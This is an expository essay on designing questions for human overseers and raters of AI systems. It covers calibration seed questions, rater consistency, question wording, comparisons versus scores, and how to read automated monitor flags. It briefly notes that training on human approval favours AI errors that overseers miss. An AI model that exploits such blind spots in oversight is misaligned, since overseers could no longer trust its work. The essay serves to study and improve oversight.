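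To find out whether the weights help with new questions, they set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination of experts beat an equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. However, the weighted combinations had a lower average calibration score (0.43 against 0.54), so their advantage came from narrower ranges. Cooke invented the method, and it won on its own measure, which is the product of the two scores. Hanea and Nane, who also favour the model, acknowledge that equal weights often perform well when people only want a best estimate. The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for weighting them this way, since about three-quarters of the experts chosen by organisers failed the calibration test.

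Seed questions should resemble the real ones in format as well as subject. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. The best seeds are predictions that someone can soon check, such as a vaccination rate due in next month's official report, because nobody can remember or look up the answer beforehand. An AI agent's developers could likewise record the owner's answer about a script, then check it by running the script on a copy of the database.

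### Finding out what people thought the question meant

A wrong answer to a seed question doesn't show why the overseer got it wrong. The shop owner may be unable to read code, or may think "safe" means free of viruses. Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to distinguish such causes. The interviewer asks people to think aloud as they answer, or to put the question in their own words and say what they thought a particular term meant.

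Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters when a dataset is important enough to justify the cost. Interviews can reveal, for example, that a rater always reads "helpful" as "informative". They also suggest a statistical test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer a question differently even though they hold similar views on what it is meant to measure.

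People can usually report what they understood a question to mean, but they are much worse at explaining how they reached a judgment. The neonatal nurses could not at first say how they recognised infections. Researchers learned more by going through specific cases with them, and found warning signs that were not yet in the medical literature. A designer should ask an overseer about a specific answer they gave, and be suspicious of general claims such as "I always check the facts first".

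### Asking again

For matters of taste or value, where no seed questions exist, a designer can still check whether a person's answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the two replies, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. For the first three, a rater's score is the share of pairs of answers that match or, on a 100-point scale, fall within about 15 points of each other. With only two options, answering by coin toss would score about one half.

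The cheapest way to check whether raters answer consistently is to repeat 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their earlier answers. Judging one rater takes 15 to 20 repeated items. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Rewording the question takes more care, because the new version must not add a requirement. For example, changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds completeness.

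Ghafouri and colleagues use these checks to sort answers into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In each example, the same person rated an identical reply more than once.

| Kind of answer | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
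| Constructed preference: the person forms a view while answering | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

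The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's ratings of an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. This doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, since they looked only at inconsistent answers. They also classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings and similar small talk were likely to be classed as non-attitudes, and all 18 such cases were. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear, because the paper puts it at 20% of closely similar pairs in the main results and 55% in an appendix.

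### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline cases. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other words. In four more pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse, but 8% of the time people rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points. Seven pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which requests were worse.

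PluriHarms claims that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and moves average ratings by about 13 points. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured consistency across similar requests, using an inconsistency ratio. Each request belongs to one or more themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated requests on the same theme alike.

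They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average. To see how this affects verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

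These details suggest the effect is smaller than claimed. Removing the inconsistent raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the 11 verdicts that changed when the researchers removed the consistent raters. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Verdicts also flip more easily on borderline requests, which Li and colleagues had favoured.

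The ratio may not measure inconsistency. Suppose five requests on one theme run from mild to severe. A careful rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while another finds the whole topic alarming and gives each one 100. If their other ratings vary equally, the alarmed rater counts as more consistent by this ratio. This could explain why "consistent" raters gave higher scores, even if the more permissive raters had real views.

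One objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is that a better statistical model of noise, perhaps with a reliability coefficient for each rater, could handle these problems. They reply convincingly that different kinds of answer need different remedies. A designer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but ask a better question when the answer depends on wording. Their other argument, that the errors lean toward permissiveness, is weaker because it depends on the ratio.

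The researchers argue that inattention doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording. Personal traits hardly predicted it, and the ratio varied more between themes than between raters, so screening out a few bad raters would not solve the problem. The researchers concede to defenders of existing training methods that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting answers in this way produces a better reward model.

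### Where the checks fail

Even perfectly consistent answers can be wrong. In Dooskin's paper, a panel of AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests in two separate runs. The panel was unanimous in both runs on 31 tests, and its two predictions matched on all of them. Yet its unanimous predictions in the later run were no better than chance.

Filtering can also remove people with unusual but real views. Li and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information, and found that some of it depends on who the raters are. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and most of the rest came from differences between the requests. Still, a filter that drops anyone who disagrees with the majority would remove some of these people for their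 views. Checking each person against their own earlier answers is fairer, but a filter based on the inconsistency ratio would still have removed mostly permissive raters. A designer should therefore review people's answers before excluding them, as Ghafouri and colleagues advise, and check whether the exclusions push the average in one direction.

Seed questions can't measure competence on work that nobody can yet judge, and success on easier work may not carry over. Hanea and Nane say that researchers still don't know how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgments and become overconfident about long-term ones. A designer can create questions with known answers by planting errors in an AI's work. But training on human approval favours errors that overseers miss, so an overseer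 who catches 90% of the planted errors may catch far fewer of the AI's own.

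## How should the question be worded and the answer recorded?

Even a competent overseer can give a misleading answer to a badly worded question. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that, among Americans with an opinion, 54% would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% would not "allow" them, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that people who collect training data for AI face the same problems as pollsters, and that few AI researchers have learned how to deal with them. A pollster asks many different questions once each, but raters usually answer the same question about many items, so one badly chosen word can bias a whole dataset.

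### Rules for wording

Each of the main rules for writing questions prevents a particular failure.

| Poor question | What goes wrong | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this reply accurate and polite?" | Nobody can answer properly if the reply is polite but wrong | Ask about accuracy and politeness separately |
| "This script looks safe to run, doesn't it?" | The wording invites a yes | "Should I run this script now, or wait until an engineer has checked it?" |
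| "Is this summary of our refund policy good?" | Each rater applies a different standard | "Could a customer claim a refund correctly after reading only this summary?" |
| "Does this program work?" (after a short demonstration) | The rater has to guess about everything the demonstration left out | "Did anything go wrong in the demonstration you watched?" |

People already tend to agree when an AI agent asks for permission, and leading wording adds to that tendency. Asking them to choose between two described courses of action gives them no proposal to agree with. Suggested answers can also lead people. Survey respondents who are reminded of their previous answer tend to report that it still applies, and Eckman and colleagues warn that raters who see a suggested label may likewise trust it too much and fail to correct its mistakes.

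Survey researchers recommend language that a 13-year-old could read. They also recommend putting any definition in the question itself, because respondents seldom follow links or hover over a word to see its meaning. The form that OpenAI's raters used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, nevertheless put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. Examples help people remember things they might otherwise omit, but if all the examples are common, people tend to forget rarer cases. A rater whose instructions illustrate "harassment" only with insults may therefore overlook a veiled threat.

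People also notice how much work each answer causes. When a "yes" in a survey leads to a string of follow-up questions, some respondents learn to say no. Raters have the same reason to overlook problems if they must explain in writing why a reply is unsafe but not why it is safe. It would be better to require similar effort for both answers, or to ask for explanations only after the rater has judged every reply.

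Earlier items affect later answers too. A very hateful post can make the next one seem mild. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, raters flagged fewer tweets as they went on, but the experiment could not show whether they had become tired or more tolerant. Randomizing the order for each rater doesn't remove such effects, but it stops them from always falling on the same items.

### Replacing "helpful" with specific criteria

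A question can follow all these rules and still depend on a word that people understand differently, such as "helpful" in the example from Ghafouri and colleagues. Suppose three raters compare replies to someone who has just lost a job. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. One reply explains the rules on unemployment benefits, another expresses sympathy, and the third lists what to do tomorrow. Each rater chooses a different reply, although they might all agree about which is the most informative, the most supportive and the most actionable. A developer who mistook this for a difference in values might train the chatbot to suit each person's taste instead of improving the question.

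DeepMind made an early attempt at asking more specific questions with its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then said whether it had.

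To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had other raters judge each one against the specific harm rules and against a single general rule against making harmful statements. The raters agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, on the same scale as kappa) than on whether it had broken the general one (0.37).

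The rules also made the answers more useful for training. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a model that judged conversations one rule at a time gave the violating conversation the higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that learned only whether a conversation was unsafe. With half the training data, the rule-by-rule model scored 81%, still higher than the general model trained on all of it.

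Criteria can be even more specific if someone writes them for each task. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek et al., 2024) had 15 annotators choose between replies to 20 queries. Some just picked the reply they preferred, others first rated both replies against a general five-point specification, and the rest first answered four to eight questions that experienced annotators had written for that query. Agreement (kappa) was 0.04 without guidance, 0.32 with the general specification and 0.52 with the tailored questions. The annotators were unanimous on 3 of the 20 queries without guidance and on 11 with the tailored questions.

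Some of this agreement comes from giving everyone the same instructions. Annotators who used the tailored questions chose the reply that passed the most questions 89% of the time, and they would have agreed just as often if the questions had tested the wrong things. Most of the researchers worked at Contextual AI, which was introducing a scoring model built around such questions.

Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of replies, many chosen because the worse reply looks better, for instance because it is at least one and a half times as long or sounds more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each pair. They worked only from the user's request, so that the replies could not influence the criteria. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies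 rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

Two people then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the better reply 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% of the time with AI-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. Two judges are very few, and the pairs were unusually deceptive, but a 31-point gap is too large to ignore. A developer who saves money by having a model write the rubric may lose most of its benefit.

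### What a checklist leaves out

Checklists cover only the problems that their writers thought of. In the Sparrow experiment, when raters tried to break the general rule, at least 19 of the conversations contained harms, such as misinformation, that none of the specific rules covered. But raters with the general rule seldom thought of trying to get financial advice from the chatbot, even though their instructions listed the rule on financial advice as an example. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule to catch whatever the specific ones miss.

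An experienced professional may also recognise good work without being able to say in advance what makes it good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as rewriting an indemnity clause to favour a client. An AI model wrote three versions of each piece of work, with instructions to make qualities such as depth, precision and judgment excellent, good or intermediate. For each task they took on, the study's 51 lawyers either scored the versions against a checklist written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

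In 67% of comparisons, the lawyers preferred the version that was meant to be better, but it scored higher on the checklists only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes and a typical checklist took 4.7. On a single criterion, two versions of different quality received the same mark about three-quarters of the time.

This may be weaker evidence for overall judgment than it looks, because the better versions were usually longer, and length may explain much of the lawyers' advantage. The researchers took 300 further pairs, rewrote the worse version in each to reverse the difference in length, and had lawyers judge them. From the results, they estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the margin by which the lawyers beat chance. Without it, the lawyers would be right about 56% of the time, barely ahead of the checklists. This comparison may be unfair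 to the lawyers, since longer legal work is often better because it covers more, and length may have raised the checklist scores too. The checklists also came from an existing benchmark, and their writers had not designed them to detect the qualities that the experiment varied.

Specific criteria don't always produce more agreement, either. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters marked students' written answers in economics and medicine. They reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine, yet they agreed fairly well about overall performance. One likely reason is that disagreements about single criteria partly cancel out in an overall mark. Specific criteria can also be as open to interpretation as "helpful". When two non-experts applied rubrics to AI-generated images in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of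 Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), their agreement was 0.92 for pictures of pallanguzhi, a South Indian board game, but 0.64 for those of a guide cane, which blind people use to find their way.

People who agree on every criterion may still weigh the criteria differently. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven annotators rate pieces of writing on several qualities and also give an overall preference. Their overall preferences often differed because some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy, and most were consistent in what they cared about. A developer who adds up the criteria with fixed weights settles these disagreements for the annotators. If the purpose is to learn what people want, it is better to ask for an overall preference too. In Sparrow's training, raters chose the best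 reply overall in one task and judged violations of single rules in another.

### The same tweets on five screens

The layout of a form can change the answers even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the form and collected three sets of labels per tweet for each version.

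| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

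The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Survey researchers would expect this, because a list of checkboxes encourages satisficing. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design, since it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied each label less often if it came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

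None of this shows which version is right. Separate questions make people consider each label, but they may also encourage people to say yes, and there is no agreed standard of hate speech to check the answers against. The researchers also compared the majority label for each tweet across versions and found only moderate agreement (alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech). Much of that disagreement may come from the labellers rather than the screens, because different people labelled each version and two groups of three would often disagree even using the same form. The overall percentages are better evidence of the screens' effect, because each is based on about 9,000 labels.

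The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version and tested them on new tweets with labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that people had labelled offensive and its accuracy on those they had not. It was 77.2% for the model trained on single-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% for the other four. For hate speech, the models ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the single-screen model was not the least accurate. These differences are small but take no extra work to avoid, and a developer who tried only one layout would not discover them.

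Using AI systems as raters makes the problem worse. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. Results typically varied between versions by about 5.7 percentage points (standard deviation), compared with about 3 points between the five human versions. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI versions varied different things, such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. Here again, getting the same labels on repeated runs is little evidence that a different version would produce them too. A model that did the same version three times gave nearly the same labels each time (median kappa 0.91), but agreed with itself noticeably less when the version changed (0.76).

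### Comparing and scoring

Overseers can record a judgment as a score, or they can say which of two items is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they place one thing on a scale. In the simplest version of his model, each item has a true value, but a person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time, so that

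P(A chosen over B) = Φ((a − b) / σ)

where a and b are the true values, σ is the amount of noise in the comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the values differ by σ, the better item has an 84% chance of being chosen. The curve is very close to the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

Comparisons avoid the problem that people use scales differently. A strict rater may give two replies 40 and 50 while a generous one gives them 80 and 90, but both prefer the same reply. However, a score from 0 to 100 can carry much more information than a choice between two items. Anyone who has the scores can also work out the order from them, though this doesn't guarantee that scores are always at least as good as comparisons.

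*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) showed that this reasoning fails for people, who evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one first. In each of its seven experiments, 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers either gave numbers or compared pairs. For example, some workers estimated the distances between pairs of American cities and others said which of two distances was greater. Comparisons derived from the estimates were wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for the direct comparisons. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, though for spelling mistakes the error rates were close, at 40% for comparing and 46% for scoring. It was also faster in every task, often taking about half the time or less.

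Fewer errors per answer are not enough to settle the matter, because each comparison says less. Suppose workers give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ. The average squared error in the estimated values is then

dσ² / n

Shah and colleagues proved that the error from comparisons depends on d and n in the same way, but with its own noise level and a factor that reflects how far apart the items may be. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and collecting more of both doesn't change which one is better.

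They checked this by estimating the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for the pitch of piano notes. Scores gave a slightly smaller error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where comparing had reduced errors least, but comparisons put the items in a better order in all three tasks. A designer who only needs a ranking should usually ask for comparisons, while one who needs to know how large the differences are should first try both formats on a few items with known answers.

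The interface that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 for teaching simulated robots shows how to record comparisons well. Contractors could mark two clips as either equally good or impossible to compare, which a single "no preference" button would have mixed together. The researchers kept the "equal" pairs and counted each as half a vote for each clip, which teaches the reward model to give the two clips similar scores.

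Contractors needed a moment to work out what was happening even in a very short clip, and long clips took more time to watch, so the researchers chose the shortest clip length at which judging time had begun to rise in proportion to length. They also told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, not what might happen next.

### When choosing and rating disagree

Choosing and scoring often measure different preferences, whereas the discussion so far assumes they measure the same one with different amounts of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues point to preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated them in 1971 with bets. For example, many people choose a 90% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $90, but ask a higher price for the second bet, even though both are worth $9 on average. A common explanation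 is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price, because both are amounts of money.

Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, because they couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both offered more for the larger one.

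More data won't remove a disagreement like this, since each format can consistently produce its own order. The dictionary example suggests trusting side-by-side comparisons for qualities that matter but are hard to judge alone, such as how complete a piece of research is. But comparisons can also draw attention to differences that a user, who normally sees only one reply, would never notice or care about. A developer who will use a reward model to train a chatbot on such differences should have some raters score replies one at a time and check whether the order stays the same.

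### Percentages and counts

The numbers in a question need as much care as the words. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about breast cancer screening. The probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive test is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. A woman tests positive. How likely is she to have cancer? Many people say somewhere around 80%, but by Bayes' rule the answer is

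(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or slightly under 8%. The same problem is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without it, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer. The counts already include how rare the disease is, so nobody has to multiply by the 1%.

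In the original experiments, the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule rose from 16% with probabilities to 46% with natural frequencies. The average benefit since then has been smaller. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found rates of about 4% and 24%, so most people still get such problems wrong even with natural frequencies. Taking all the counts from one group also matters, because "80 out of 100 women with cancer and 96 out of 1,000 without" uses whole numbers but still leaves readers to work out how many women have cancer.

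Overseers face the same problem when an automated monitor flags an AI agent's action as dangerous. If the monitor had the same error rates as the screening test, and one action in a hundred were dangerous, only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. An overseer who reads that the monitor "catches 80% of dangerous actions" could easily treat every flag as almost certainly correct, or start to ignore flags after a dozen false alarms. The screen could instead show that, of the last 1,000 actions, the monitor flagged 103, and 8 of those were dangerous. Someone would first have to check what happened in all 103 cases.

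## Who should be asked about what?

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they believed would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and the city council argued about which bullet was best without having agreed on what a bullet should do.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, divided the question. They asked policymakers and members of the public how much weight to give to stopping an attacker, limiting injury and protecting bystanders. They asked technical experts to score each available bullet on those three qualities, but not to recommend one. They combined the scores with the weights to find a bullet that was expected to have more stopping power than the old one without a greater risk of injury,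 and the council accepted it.

The same division would help the shop owner whose AI agent asks whether a migration script is safe, because a database engineer could estimate the risk without knowing what the shop can afford to lose, and the owner could value the loss without reading code. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of losing a day's orders at 5%. The owner says losing them would be as bad as paying $4,000, and waiting for a review that removes the risk would cost $300. The expected loss from running the script now is 0.05 × $4,000 = $200, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should go ahead. If the engineer had said 10%, the expected loss would be $400 and the agent should wait.

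Open-ended consultation tends to mix the two kinds of answer. Robin Gregory, who studies public involvement in policy, argues that giving hundreds of people ten or fifteen minutes each to speak implicitly encourages them to be superficial or one-dimensional. The result is a long list of concerns, including facts coloured by the speakers' worldviews. Asking raters to write in a comment box what is wrong with a chatbot's reply could easily have the same result.

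Facts and values never separate completely. Choosing which consequences the experts will estimate is itself a value judgment. If the list in Denver had left out bystanders, no set of weights could have accounted for them. It therefore makes sense for the people affected to draw up the list before the experts start. Experts' own values may also influence their estimates, as when a cautious engineer says 10% but believes 5%. Cooke's seed questions can reveal this if it happens often.

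### Values people have and values they must work out

The shop example assumes that the owner can say how bad a day's lost orders would be. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff questioned this kind of assumption in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, which describes two opposing views. The first view is that people already know what they want on most subjects, so a researcher only has to ask clearly and avoid influencing them. The second is that people have a few basic values, such as fairness or their family's safety, and have to work out what these imply for any less familiar question.

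Fischhoff thought that each view fits some questions, and listed conditions under which people are likely to have a ready answer. It helps if the subject is familiar, matters to them personally, and has come up in public discussion without much controversy. It also helps if the choice has few consequences, which are certain, similar in kind and already part of the person's experience. A ready answer is less likely when someone has to answer in conflicting roles, such as parent and employee.

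The shop owner meets most of these conditions when asked which orders must not go missing this week. The owner would find it much harder to say what chance of losing the customer database is worth accepting to save $300, because that requires weighing money against a small probability of something the owner has never experienced.

A researcher who wrongly assumes that people have a ready answer will record a precise figure that they haven't thought through, while one who wrongly assumes the opposite may obscure a clear opinion with unnecessary help, or talk the person out of it. The $300 question warrants the help, since an hour of the owner's time is a small loss compared with a lost database.

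People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Fischhoff, Welch and Fredrick (1999), in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, point out that people add details to a sketchy question to make it real enough to answer, and ignore some details in a detailed one to make it manageable. An owner who agrees to "a small risk of data loss" may be picturing losing one afternoon of orders, while the engineer means losing every customer record.

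Environmental economists have long faced the problem of unformed values in surveys that ask what people would pay to protect things like wetlands. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, blame many of these surveys' problems on the unrealistic mental effort needed to produce a single figure. They propose building the value up from parts. People would list what matters to them and say how much of one thing they would give up for another, and an analyst would combine the answers.

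Ralph Keeney and colleagues tried a procedure of this kind to find out what members of the West German public valued in long-term energy policy, planning to combine those values with experts' assessments of the facts. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports that the values from the formal procedure conflicted substantially with the participants' intuitive judgments, but that the participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so. This is encouraging, although people may also defer to an analyst with a model, and there is no independent record of their "true" values to check the result against.

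### Whose standard the answer should follow

Separating facts from values leaves open whose values should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate a chatbot's replies. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decision counts even if no one can show it is correct. The role determines whom to recruit and how to word the question.

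| Matter to settle | Whom to ask | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's tone | Raters who judge as the designers would | "Which reply best fits our style guide?" |
| Whether a medicine dose is correct | People with the relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this dose right?" |
| Whether a song lyric is offensive | A representative sample of the community | "Would most people here find this offensive?" |
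| Whether to take a side in a political controversy | A randomly chosen, representative group | "Should the chatbot be allowed to say this?" |

Mixing raters' roles can defeat a project's purpose. OpenAI's researchers said they were training InstructGPT to match their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening is reasonable if raters stand in for the designers, but it would be a mistake in a project meant to learn what the public finds offensive, because it would exclude people who disagree with the designers. Agreement among raters is also a poor test of quality when the aim is to learn how opinions differ.

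OpenAI also told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that it is unclear from this whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own view, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. Nobody has properly tested this, but it would be easy to give randomly chosen groups of raters the same replies with different wordings from the table.

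Authority is the hardest role to give raters in practice. Coyne accepts that one paid rater has no authority over anybody, and that even a representative group has it only if the company agrees to be bound by its answers, which companies seldom explicitly say they will do. A company that picks the questions and can ignore the answers is only running an opinion poll. If it then claims that the public decided, it shifts responsibility for its own choices onto the raters.

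### Asking experts about things they can observe

Experts on the facts also need questions they can answer. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Lara Wolfson advised in 1998 that analysts should ask experts only about observable quantities, not about the parameters of a statistical model. For example, an engineer can draw on having seen migrations succeed and fail, but can't observe a model's parameters directly.

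Suppose an analyst wants to describe an engineer's beliefs about how often migrations lose records. A common choice is a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Few engineers could say what a and b should be, but the analyst can work them out from two ordinary questions:

- How likely is the next migration to lose records? The engineer says 10%.
- Suppose you then watched ten migrations and none lost any. How likely would the one after that be to lose records? The engineer says 5%.

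Under this model the first answer equals a / (a + b), and the second equals a / (a + b + 10). The only solution is a = 1 and b = 9, so the engineer's opinion carries as much weight as having watched ten migrations, one of which lost records. If the engineer had answered 9% to the second question, a + b would be 90, and ten new cases would hardly change the engineer's opinion.

Another advantage of asking about observable events is that someone can check the answers later. No event could confirm or refute a rating of a reply's harmfulness from 1 to 10. The answer to "If 100 parents read this reply, how many would complain?" can be checked, but it is a prediction about other people, so the question suits a project meant to measure the community's standard rather than the rater's own.

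Several experts usually do better than one, provided they don't simply copy each other. The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is designed to let experts share what they know without pressing them to agree:

1. Each expert privately answers a question about an observable quantity. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in their range.
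2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The experts compare evidence, and sort out any different readings of the question.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers. Nobody has to change their mind.
4. The analyst adjusts the ranges to a common level of confidence and averages them.

For example, an expert might expect 10 failures and be 60% sure that the number will be between 4 and 22. To compare this range with other experts' 90% ranges, we can multiply the distance from 10 to each end by 90/60, which gives a range of 1 to 28. This is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes that a range widens in proportion to the confidence level.

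Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 participants in eight groups, who predicted 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined judgments were almost always better than those of individuals. Discussion cleared up ambiguous wording, and participants' second answers were better than their first. The benefit of combining judgments is better established than the benefit of discussion, because everyone went through both rounds and some of the later improvement may have come from thinking again.

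### "Is the answer in my field?"

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's illness may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease. This answer is a complementary label, which rules out one option without identifying the correct one.

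The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers choose one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct option, while a no rules out one wrong option, and the researchers then check whether the AI model chose it.

Merely counting how often the model avoids the excluded option would flatter it, because a wrong answer often avoids that option too. But the size of the effect is known. Let A be the model's accuracy. A correct answer always avoids the excluded option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, any of which the no is equally likely to exclude, so it avoids the excluded option with probability (K − 2) / (K − 1). The expected share of cases in which the model avoids the excluded option is therefore

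q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2) / (K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the model avoids the excluded one in 280 of 300 cases. Then q is 0.933 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80. Counting failures gives the same result. The model chose the excluded option 20 times, and each wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being the excluded option, so probably about 60 of the 300 answers were wrong.

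A complementary label, which only rules out an option, gives less information than a full label, so it takes more of them to reach the same precision. With K options and an accuracy of A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many. With four options and an accuracy of 0.80, the ratio is 3.5, so 350 complementary labels match 100 full labels. With 16 options and an accuracy of 0.20, the ratio is 71.

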